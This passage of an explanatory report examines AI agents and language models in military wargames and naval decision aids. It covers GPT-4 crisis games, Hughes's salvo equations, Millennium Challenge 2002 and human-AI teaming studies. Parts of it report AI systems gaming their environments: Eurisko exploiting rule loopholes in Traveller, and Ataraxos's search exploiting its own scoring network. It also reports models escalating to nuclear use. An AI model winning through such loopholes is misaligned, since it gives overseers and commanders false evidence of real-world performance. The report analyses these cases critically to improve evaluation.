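*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a related game held in December 2023 by NSI, the George Mason institute behind the Arctic game. It was based on a scenario from Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Lamparth's co-authors. In the game, the destroyer USS Barry breaks down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces stop the rest of its carrier group from helping. Two versions of a senior White House committee managed the crisis, one made up of people and the other with GPT-4 playing every member. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

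The human players threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 concentrated on defence and on high-level diplomacy to reduce tensions. China backed down against the human players, but it responded to GPT-4 by attacking Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands held by Taiwan, in preparation for an invasion.

This looks like a win for the people, but it is one game without a proper control. The China team was played by Americans whom the institute had not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The people's firmness was also partly a bluff, because they had decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, and a different China team might have tested it.

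Lamparth and colleagues warned that language models can be more aggressive than experts, but GPT-4 was clearly less aggressive than the people in this study. The two studies used different people, instructions and ways of choosing actions, any of which could explain the contrast. Neither result reliably predicts how GPT-4 would behave in another game.

The Taiwan game produced more useful evidence about GPT-4 as an adviser. GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid, public communication and countering Chinese propaganda, which the human committee had not considered. In debriefs, committee members said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI had suggested them during the game.

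Counting good ideas that people missed may be a better test of an adviser than a rating or a measure of resemblance. But the count favours long lists, which usually contain more good ideas than short ones, and GPT-4 tried to cover nearly everything. People can also praise an idea afterwards without giving up anything to carry it out. In a real crisis, the committee would have to divide its attention between an evacuation plan and the ships in the strait.

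### Judging whether a model acts like Russia

ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in the institute's Arctic game of November 2025, and experts rated how closely it resembled the Russian government. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under military escort, near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The 15 NATO representatives, from 12 countries, had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged film that portrayed the boarding as aggression.

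The NATO officers and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed its behaviour. They recognised the combination of legal claims, deniable operations and limited military pressure, but found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it increased pressure steadily, without the sudden, disproportionate moves the specialists expected from the Kremlin. NSI partly blames its own instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than Vladimir Putin's personality.

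The reviewers gave reasons for their assessments, so the institute can use them to improve the game. The Latvian officer noticed that the model had cited a maritime convention to justify a safety zone around the platform, but the convention doesn't provide for such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. A supervisor checked the model's output for obvious errors, but both mistakes still got into the game.

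The reviewers could compare the model only with their own ideas of what Russia would do, and they disagreed on some points. No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so it is unclear whether people would have seemed more realistic. The game's timing is also unclear, because NSI says in one place that all five turns together covered about 24 hours and in another that each turn did. An oil export ban within hours of a boarding attempt would be a much more impulsive decision than one made a day later.

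### Two lists of findings at Global 21

At Global 21, the US Naval War College compared analyses instead of plans. Compton and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the college kept the findings from MAGE, its AI analysis tool, separate from the analysts' findings until it compared the two.

Keeping the lists apart matters because analysts who had read the software's findings might have repeated them or stopped looking for others. Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many findings both missed. Suppose the analysts report ten findings and the software reports 12, with six in common. The analysts have found half of the software's findings. If the two worked independently and every finding is correct, the analysts have probably found about half of all possible findings, so the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different findings, so both missed about four. The real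 number missed would probably be higher, because people and software both tend to notice the obvious points.

Experts also have to judge whether the six findings that only the software reported are discoveries or mistakes, and they should not know which list each finding came from.

In Compton and colleagues' experience, the software struggled to combine information from different kinds of sources and to separate important developments from minor ones. The college used tools available on its secure gaming network, so the strongest commercial models may not share these weaknesses. The new analysis and simulation tools also needed more computing equipment, specialists and space, and a comparison of findings would leave out these requirements.

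### Can a model stand in for a person?

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even if a language model mirrored people's actions and decision-making in a wargame, it could still fail to capture how weird people are.

The results above give this argument some support. Lamparth's models made much the same choices for pacifists as for sociopaths, and the specialists on Russia did not see the volatility they expected. A model can be accurate on average but miss the unusual cases that matter most. Suppose one admiral in 20 would attack against all advice. A model that always made the typical choice would be right about the other 19, but wrong about the one an opponent most needs to prepare for.

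In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about human behaviour. They were discussing experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three models play simulated nuclear crises against each other. Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games. Panda and Reddie suggest that models learn to escalate because their training texts contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

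The best answer to Cohen was published about a month earlier in War on the Rocks. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* predicts that governments will increasingly use AI to inform national security decisions, and recommends including AI in wargames so that officials can see how those decisions hold up under stress. A model used this way doesn't have to imitate a person, because its own behaviour is part of what the game is testing. The article also argues that wargames should work more like scientific experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to separate real effects from chance. Software makes repetition much easier, since it doesn't need a panel of officers for every game.

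In the researchers' own small trial, AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the game gave Red the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the goals in a game may matter more than any tendency the models picked up in training, but the researchers acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. Repeated games could also help explain why GPT-4 seemed so much less aggressive at George Mason than Lamparth's results would suggest.

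However, repeating games with a model does not show how people would play. After 1,000 games, researchers might know that the model escalates in 30 per cent of them, give or take 3 points, but the figure for people could still be 10 or 60 per cent. Only games with human players can establish that figure. Cohen's argument is therefore strong against replacing people in wargames, but much weaker against using models to study how AI-assisted decisions go wrong. A plan that works against a calm and consistent simulated enemy may also fail against a commander who is neither, so the argument matters for planning aids too.

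## Whether winning in a simulation carries over to sea

Transfer is the extent to which performance in a simulation holds in real operations. People who expect an agent's tactics to work at sea rely on two premises, that the agent wins in the simulation and that the simulation captures what decides real fights. A plan that would beat a realistic enemy can still fail if the simulation misrepresents the ships, radars or missiles.

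A fair match can show that the agent wins, but it is harder to show that the simulation captures what matters. The simulation has to do so in the battles the agent brings about as well as the ones officers normally fight. It might be accurate when both sides follow ordinary doctrine but badly wrong when one side does something bizarre. Officers seldom do, but an agent that plays millions of games will try many bizarre things and keep doing whatever wins.

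### The salvo equations

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, devised a model of missile combat simple enough to work through by hand. Wills (2022) calls Hughes's salvo equations a standard way to understand cruise missile combat. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) treats missiles as arriving in a single pulse, which the defenders either stop or don't, whereas older models treated a gun battle as a continuous exchange in which ships wear each other down.

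If forces A and B each fire one salvo at the other, B's losses are:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔB | Ships in force B that the salvo puts out of action |
| A, B | Number of ships in each force |
| α | Well-aimed missiles that each ship in A fires |
| b₃ | Well-aimed missiles that each ship in B can stop |
| b₁ | Hits needed to put one ship in B out of action |

A missile is well aimed if it would hit a target that did nothing to avoid it. A ship out of action can't fight again in that battle, but it may still be afloat. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action. A negative result means no losses, and a force can't lose more ships than it has. A's losses follow the same formula with the two sides swapped.

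Suppose sides A and B each have three ships, each ship fires four well-aimed missiles, and one hit puts a ship out of action. A's salvo contains 12 missiles. If each of B's ships can stop three missiles, B stops nine and loses (4 × 3 − 3 × 3) / 1 = 3 ships, its whole force. If each can stop four, B stops all 12 and loses no ships.

A's best tactic changes just as sharply. If B's ships can stop three missiles each, A should fire as soon as it finds them, because it can disable all of them before they fire back. If they can stop four each, firing immediately wastes A's missiles and may give away its position. A would do better to wait for a fourth ship, which would raise the salvo to 16 missiles, enough for four to get through and disable all of B's ships. An agent trained in a simulation where each enemy ship could stop three missiles would learn to shoot on sight. It could win nearly every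 game there and still give bad advice to a fleet facing ships that can stop four.

Hughes also accounts for the defenders' alertness, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies b₃. With the same equipment, a ship that could stop four missiles at full alertness stops only three when alertness is 0.75. He treats scouting similarly. If A knows B's position only well enough to aim three-quarters of its 12 missiles well, they count as nine, and a force that can stop nine loses nothing.

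Hughes calls such circumstances unstable. He found that the risk of instability grows as a fleet's combat power increases relative to its ability to survive, and he blames much of it on how few hits modern warships can take. If disabling a ship took two hits instead of one, B would lose the equivalent of one and a half ships to the three missiles that got through.

The equations exaggerate how sudden the change is, because they assume that ships stop every missile up to a limit and none beyond it. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) adds chance to the model. As a simple illustration, if the defenders have a 75 per cent chance of stopping each of the 12 missiles, an average of three get through, and B escapes without a hit about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, an average of 0.6 get through, and B escapes without a hit 54 per cent of the time. The change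 is now gradual, but the decision to fire still depends on a number that A can only estimate.

A detailed simulation such as Command would calculate this number instead of taking a three or a four as an input. But the radar ranges, reaction times and interception chances it uses are also estimates, and those for enemy ships are likely to be the least accurate.

### Winning through the rules

An agent can also win by using rules that have nothing to do with war. The best-known naval example is Eurisko, the program that won the Traveller championships of 1981 and 1982. *EURISKO* (1983), by the program's creator, Lenat, describes how it won.

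Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships and chose about 50 features for each ship. Lenat gave Eurisko a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The program changed the design, ran simulated battles between fleets, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. By 1983 it had run for 1,300 hours. Lenat went through the results each morning, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent.

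Most of the other entrants in 1981 entered fleets of about 20 big ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy lost five of its 20 ships in the first exchange of fire, and Eurisko lost 15 of its 96. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left.

Some of the design exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

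The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that normal weapons couldn't hit. Eurisko discovered its value by accident, when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that the winners couldn't destroy. If the battle went badly, the tiny ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

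Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of its work might apply to real naval design. He had chosen the game partly because any 100-page model of the world was bound to have flaws that a program could exploit.

The crew trick is plainly worthless at sea, but preferring many ships to a few large ones might work there. Hughes found that having more ships was the most consistently useful advantage in missile combat. In his model, a fleet with half as many ships as its enemy can fight on equal terms only if each ship has twice the striking power, defences and staying power of an enemy ship. A tactic that works in two models with different rules is more believable than one that works in a single model, though neither model is a real battle.

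The 1982 fleet gives more reason for caution. The organisers had banned repairs during battle and made other rule changes, so the best design Eurisko could find went from slow, armoured ships to a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. A software update to a naval simulation could change an agent's advice in the same way, without any change in the real ships.

More recent programs can exploit a scoring system that they learned themselves, as Ataraxos's search did when Sokota and colleagues removed its restraint. The problem appeared in games against other programs. A high score from the network could not have revealed it, because the search was exploiting that same network.

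### Millennium Challenge 2002

People find exploits too, and it can be hard to tell whether they have found a fault in the model or a weakness in the fleet. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, an experiment that combined live troops with computer simulation. Blue represented the United States in 2007, and Red represented a fictional hostile power in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red. The Spokesman-Review quotes General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the experiment, as promising "free play" and a chance for Van Riper to win.

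After Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper used small boats to find its fleet, then attacked first with a large salvo of cruise missiles. By the usual count, he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers put the ships back in the game and carried on.

The simulation did have a fault that hurt Blue. The National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper's own report, now partly declassified, describes how a problem in the links between simulation programs stopped one type of Blue missile from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had already assessed the damage to Blue's fleet. He then removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that this would have saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

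The correction favored Blue by assuming that Blue would have stopped every air-launched missile without using up interceptors it needed for the others. If the officer was right, the fault doesn't explain the defeat. But he was only one judge, and Van Riper had an interest in showing that his attack had worked.

Other faults in the simulation helped Blue. Blue's ships fired 117 advanced missiles to defend against ballistic missiles, although the navy expected to have only 50 suitable missiles by 2008, a year after the game was set. Van Riper concluded that nobody should draw lessons from Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles. A simulation can therefore underestimate a fleet in one part of a battle and overestimate it in another.

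The scenario may have mattered more than the missile fault. Blue's carrier and amphibious groups were already in the Gulf when play began, because the organisers had not allowed Red to lay mines or attack ships on the way in. This spared Blue a dangerous approach but also left its ships within easy reach of Red's weapons. A real commander might have kept them further away, though Blue had to protect shipping and land troops, which would probably have brought it close to shore eventually.

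A proper test would have repeated the attack with the fault repaired, the fleet in different positions and Red free to choose its tactics, but the organisers had other priorities. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a transcript of a Pentagon briefing, Kernan explained that the services could spare some of their equipment only for a limited time because they needed it for real operations. Although simulated ships were easy to reset, it was hard to keep thousands of troops waiting.

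That was a good reason to refloat the ships, but the exercise could no longer test Van Riper's tactics afterwards. The control group recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had adjusted the figures to leave Blue enough ships to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces in Van Riper's place. Zenko (2015) writes in *Millennium Challenge* that the Red team learned the organisers had scripted the results so that US forces would win.

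If an agent wins with a strange tactic, its developers should test whether the tactic works only in the simulation. They can list the features of the simulation on which it depends, change them one at a time and run the battle another thousand times without needing any troops. If the tactic stops working when missiles fly 5 per cent slower, a commander should not rely on it. If it still works after every reasonable change, it may exploit a real weakness.

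### Checking a combat model

Military organisations check simulations through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation assesses how closely the model matches the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is good enough for that use.

The missile fault in Millennium Challenge was a failure of verification, since nobody had intended Blue's missiles to ignore air-launched weapons. Kernan's command had joined 42 simulation programs. Each could have worked correctly alone and still caused errors when exchanging information with the others. In Traveller, the program applied the crew rule exactly as the designers had written it, so verification would not have caught the problem with the rule, but validation should have.

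How accurate a simulation must be also depends on its use. A simulation that gets some missile ranges wrong can still be good enough for training officers, because they still practise searching, sharing information and making decisions under pressure. An agent trained in it would learn the wrong ranges and might build its tactics around them. Evaluators should therefore decide separately whether a simulation is good enough for training agents, even if it is accredited for training officers.

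Comparing a model with real battles is harder. Hughes discusses a 1990 thesis in which T. R. Beall, a student at the school, tested simple models on historical naval battles. The models reproduced the main features of a battle when Beall supplied details such as which ships fought, when they opened fire, which targets they chose and how often they hit. Hughes argues that no model, however detailed, could have reproduced the battles without that information, and he puts the power of combat models to predict a battle in advance at "nil".

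Hughes therefore prefers the term "corroboration", meaning that evidence can strengthen a model but never prove it. He is more hopeful about naval models than about models of land warfare. On land, terrain protects the defenders, and gunfire can win ground by forcing the enemy to take cover, even if it kills few of them. At sea there is no terrain to hide behind, and navies win mainly by putting ships out of action, which is easier to count.

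Beall's evidence came from history, which includes few battles with missiles. Argentina used Exocet missiles against British ships in the Falklands in 1982, and warships have more recently defended themselves in the Red Sea. In an article written during the Red Sea operation, the Center for Maritime Strategy pointed out that nobody had yet fired a mass salvo of missiles at a naval force, so it was still hard to know what would happen in a real attack of that size.

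A ship's record against single missiles is limited evidence of how it would handle a salvo. Suppose a ship has stopped all 20 missiles fired at it one at a time. Its true chance of stopping such a missile could still be as low as 83 per cent, by the method used earlier for the dogfights. At that rate, an average of two missiles from a salvo of 12 would get through. The real number could be higher, because a ship that can track and shoot at one missile may not manage four arriving together.

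Ships in the Red Sea also did not always perform as designed. The Center for Maritime Strategy says that systems integration problems took the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt out of the operation, and that a Belgian frigate had similar problems. A simulation based on the designers' figures would have given both ships working defences.

When data are scarce, evaluators often ask experts whether a simulated battle looks reasonable, a check called face validation. Experts can catch obvious mistakes this way, as Livsey did with the missile boat that came too close to the frigate. But experts who distrust unfamiliar plans might also reject a surprise attack like Van Riper's if a program proposed it.

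### Whether rankings carry over

A commander only needs to know which option is better, not exactly how many ships will survive. A simulation could get every loss figure wrong and still rank the options correctly. For example, if it made all missiles 20 per cent too accurate, both sides might lose more ships in every battle than they would at sea, but the better plan could still come out ahead.

Hughes designed a measure for comparisons of this kind, the fractional exchange ratio:

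FER = (ΔB / B) / (ΔA / A)

The fractional exchange ratio between two naval forces, A and B, is the share of B's force that A puts out of action divided by the share of its own force that A loses. If A disables half of B and loses a quarter of its own ships, the ratio is 2, and any figure above 1 favours A. Hughes proposes the ratio for comparing forces that cost the same, because nobody knows in advance where they will fight or how well. He still describes results from his salvo equations as "merely indicative".

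The earlier example shows that some rankings are more reliable than others. Suppose A must choose between firing all 12 missiles at once and firing two salvoes of six, and B's ships can stop the same number of missiles in each salvo, whatever its size.

| Missiles each ship in B can stop per salvo | B's losses from one salvo of 12 | B's losses from two salvoes of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ships | 3 ships |
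| 2 | 3 ships | None |
| 3 | 3 ships | None |
| 4 | None | None |

One large salvo does at least as well as two small ones in every row, so A can prefer it without knowing much about B's defences. But the better choice between firing at once and waiting for a fourth ship reverses between the last two rows. An agent's general preference for concentrating its missiles may therefore carry over to sea even if its judgement about when to attack does not.

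To test whether rankings carry over more widely, a navy could choose ten tactics, record how the simulation ranks them, and then rank them again by their results in exercises with real ships and crews. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten tactics make 45 pairs, so if 36 agree and nine disagree, tau is (36 − 9) / 45, or 0.6. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and unrelated rankings would give 0 on average.

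The ten tactics should include those the agent chooses most often as well as those officers already use, because the simulation could rank the officers' tactics correctly and still be wrong about the agent's. An agent searches for whatever scores best in the simulation, so it tends to pick tactics that the simulation overrates. Suppose 100 tactics are equally good in reality, but errors in the simulation shift their scores randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top tactic will score about 25 points above average, entirely because of error.

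Exercises at sea would test how well crews search, communicate and react, but the missiles would usually be simulated, so the navy would still need live firings against target drones to check its estimates of how often missiles are intercepted. Exercises are also too expensive to repeat many times. The navy would need roughly 95 runs of each tactic to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one that wins 60 per cent of battles and one that wins 40 per cent. It could learn more from each run by also measuring how long each side took to find the other, which side fired first and how many missiles it aimed at real targets.

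A cheaper first step would be to rank the same tactics in a second simulation built by a different team. If the agent's top tactic dropped from first place to eighth, the navy would have good reason to suspect a loophole before sending any ships to sea. If it stayed first, that would be encouraging, unless both teams had copied their missile data from the same source.

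## How much an aid improves a commander's decisions

Even if an agent's tactics would work at sea, a commander who receives them as advice still has to understand them, decide whether to follow them and carry them out. Advisory value is the improvement in a person's decisions that comes from using an aid, compared with deciding without it:

advisory value = result with the aid − result without the aid

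The result can be the share of decisions an officer gets right, the number of ships that survive or any other measure that suits the task. The formula does not include the agent's own playing strength. An agent that beats every officer in the fleet has an advisory value of zero if they ignore its advice, and a negative value if reading it makes them respond too late to a missile. A much weaker program could have a higher advisory value if it reminds a tired officer of a forgotten contact.

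### When a person and an aid do better than either alone

Suppose an officer has to decide 100 times whether to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile. The officer alone is right 70 times, and an aid that recommends an answer each time is right 85 times. When the officer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision, the officer rejects 12 of the 85 correct recommendations and 10 of the 15 wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right one. The officer and the aid together are therefore right 73 + 10 = 83 times.

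The aid's advisory value is 83 − 70, or 13 more right decisions out of 100. But the officer would have been right in 85 cases by accepting every recommendation. Complementarity, in which person and aid together do better than either alone, would have required at least 86 right decisions.

If the aid is right in a cases, and the person discards d correct recommendations and corrects c wrong ones, then:

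pair's score = a − d + c

The pair beats the aid only if c is greater than d, which means the person must correct wrong advice more often than they discard right advice. In the example, c is 10 and d is 12, so the pair does worse than the aid. If the person alone scores higher than the aid, the pair has to beat the person too, so c must exceed d by more than the difference between the person's score and the aid's.

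The officer has 85 chances to discard good advice and only 15 to correct bad advice, so to beat the aid, the officer must be more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. This officer rejects 67 per cent of the wrong ones and 14 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only 4.7. With an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, the required ratio rises to 19. If the officer kept rejecting advice at the same rates, the pair would make about 85 correct decisions, slightly more than before but ten fewer than the aid alone.

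The best score the officer and the aid can reach together depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose that the officer, deciding alone, would be right in 60 of the cases the aid gets right and in ten of the cases it gets wrong. An officer who always knew when to trust the aid could reach 95. If the officer and the aid were wrong about the same aircraft, even careful checking would not let the officer correct the aid's mistakes.

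### Why a strong player can give poor advice

A move that works well for an AI agent can work badly for an officer who follows the agent's advice. Ataraxos's forecasts in Stratego, for example, assume that Ataraxos will also choose the later moves. Suppose an agent can split a carrier group into three or keep it together. Splitting it wins 80 per cent of battles when the agent coordinates every ship, but only 45 per cent when a human staff does. Keeping it together wins 65 per cent for the agent and 60 per cent for the staff. The agent would recommend splitting the group, and the staff would win fewer battles by following that advice.

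Asking the agent for every later move would help, but the officer would then do little more than pass on its orders. If the connection failed halfway, the staff would also be left with three scattered groups they didn't know how to use. Developers could instead use a model of a typical officer to predict the later moves in the agent's search. Building that model would require records of human games, which are much scarcer than self-play games.

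The agent may also give reasons that an officer can't check. For example, a search might rank one move above another because their average forecasts are 0.52 and 0.50. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) made a similar criticism of older aids that looked for the best solution. Experienced officers under time pressure rarely list their options and score each one. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met, remember a response that worked, and use the remaining time to check whether it is feasible. The paper argued that an aid should support this way of thinking, since officers can't evaluate advice by a method they have no time to use.

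The agent's goal may also differ from the commander's. Suppose the agent was trained with a reward of 20 points for destroying a hostile aircraft and a penalty of 20 for destroying a neutral one. It would recommend firing whenever an aircraft was more than 50 per cent likely to be hostile. A commander who thinks that shooting down an airliner is 50 times as bad as failing to shoot down an attacker would want to be at least 98 per cent sure. The agent would therefore recommend firing at an aircraft that was 80 per cent likely to be hostile, which would be a terrible decision by the commander's standards. An aid that displayed the 80 per cent instead of a recommendation would let commanders apply their own threshold.

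### USS Vincennes and TADMUS

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare* (St. John, 1998) notes that the plane was destroyed only seven minutes after take-off. In 1987 the commander of the frigate Stark had made the opposite mistake, deciding that an approaching Iraqi jet was not a threat, and two Exocet missiles hit the ship.

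According to Hutchins and colleagues, these two disasters led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Making crews quicker to fire would have helped the Stark but made another Vincennes more likely, so an aid had to help officers tell the two situations apart.

The researchers first watched experienced officers use existing equipment in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused contact number 7003 with 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout a scenario despite new information.

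The team then built displays for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting. One display plotted an aircraft's recent height and distance alongside the ranges of its weapons and the ship's own weapons. Another listed the contacts that most needed attention. A timeline showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already carried out. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, and the assumptions behind each view.

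TADMUS's designers deliberately left most decisions to the officers, so the programme mainly tested whether better displays help people. Its results don't show that officers would benefit from a game-playing agent's recommendations. The programme is still useful evidence because it compared skilled naval teams with and without an aid, which most research on agents has not done.

Morrison and colleagues ran their trial with eight expert teams. Each team worked through four crowded scenarios in a simulated control room, two with its usual displays and two with the new ones added. The researchers varied the order between teams so that practice, or one unusually hard scenario, would not favour either condition. At set moments they asked each team which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

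With the aid, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. There was little difference by the end, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the aid were also more likely to take defensive action against imminent threats in time, and they spent less time reading sensor data to each other. The officers rated the aid's usefulness 5.97 out of 7 on average.

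Morrison and colleagues tested only eight teams, which is a small sample. Their test for the drop in spoken sensor data has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired comparisons. Some of these must have come from the same team, so they were not independent, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Teams also received all the displays together, so the trial could not show which one helped.

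More seriously, the results don't include a count of mistaken engagements. The teams took more timely action against real threats, as the Stark's crew should have done. The officers also thought the panel of evidence would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the results don't show whether it did. The numbers of warnings to aircraft and of contacts tracked with fire-control radar didn't change. Several experts doubted whether those numbers meant much, since a commander with a clear picture might sensibly avoid provoking an aircraft that was probably harmless.

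### A list of options changes the orders

St. John's follow-up experiment shows that even a simple list can affect experts. Sixteen US Navy officers looked at printed snapshots of aircraft approaching their ship in the Persian Gulf. Eight had served as tactical action officers or commanding officers, and the other eight had less experience. They had 15 seconds per snapshot to give an order, and they also rated how threatening the aircraft was.

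Each snapshot included a list of possible responses, from basic monitoring to attack. One version showed every response for every aircraft. A tailored version showed only the five mildest responses for an aircraft that was probably commercial, and only the stronger ones for a probable enemy. A combined version showed every response and used colours to mark those that suited the aircraft. The researchers told the officers that the listed responses were only suggestions and that they could order anything, or nothing.

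When the aircraft was probably commercial, officers gave milder orders after seeing the short, tailored list than after seeing either full list. Their threat ratings stayed about the same. St. John concluded that the list affected which responses they considered, but not their view of the aircraft. Some officers ran a finger down the list and decided on each item in turn. The more experienced officers were just as susceptible, although comparing two groups of eight could easily miss a moderate difference.

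The experiment measured influence rather than the value of the advice, because it did not establish which orders were right. Milder orders might have saved Flight 655, but the same short list would have been dangerous if the "commercial" aircraft had been an attacker. The experiment also suggests that a planning aid could shape a commander's decision just by leaving out an option, even if the commander disagrees with how it ranks the rest. Evaluators need to record what officers order, because asking them how they understand the situation would not reveal this effect.

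The researchers asked ten officers which version they preferred. Seven chose the combined version, three chose the plain full list, and none chose the tailored list. Some of the three chose the full list because they distrusted any suggestion that might bias them. These preferences don't show in which direction the tailored list changed people's orders.

### What other fields have found

Much more evidence comes from outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

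The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39. On average, AI had clear advisory value but there was no complementarity, as with the officer who was right in 83 cases.

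The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, which used the same design and an AI system of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
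|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in the example | 70% | 85% | 83% | +13 | −2 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The hotel-review task had the larger advisory value, but only the bird task showed complementarity. By the formula above, people judging hotel reviews rejected a correct recommendation four more times per 100 than they corrected a wrong one. People identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on the AI. If so, a naval agent that outplays most officers could still help them a lot, but would probably do better without their corrections.

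The average gain of 0.64 is probably too high, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people. The average shortfall of 0.23 may be too large, because it compares the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored better alone, and luck tends to inflate the better of two scores. Luck may have inflated the figure for the best tool in DASH 3 in the same way. The experiments also varied so much that neither average is a good prediction for any particular aid.

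The result also depended on the kind of task. The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 of the 370 results, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Identifying a contact is a choice from fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to creating something, so the finding gives some support to the DASH participant who valued the software's plans as drafts to build on.

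Explanations made no significant difference on average, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. Explaining an agent's unreadable advice might therefore do little to improve the officer's decisions. Dividing the work may be more promising. For example, an aid could calculate which interceptor to fire at which missile while the officer decides which contacts are hostile. But only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

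A navy may not need complementarity. If it has already decided that an officer must make the final decision, it should compare the pair with an officer who has no aid. The pair may also be preferable to a more accurate aid if the person catches rare but disastrous errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. In the example, the pair makes two more mistakes than the aid. If the extra mistakes are needless radio warnings and the officer's corrections prevent the destruction of an airliner, most commanders would choose the pair.

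### Newer military experiments

Military studies of this kind have remained scarce since TADMUS. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) observed a field trial of a digital support system for land warfare. In *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*, they complained that people often claimed, without proper testing, that such systems would produce quicker and better-informed decisions.

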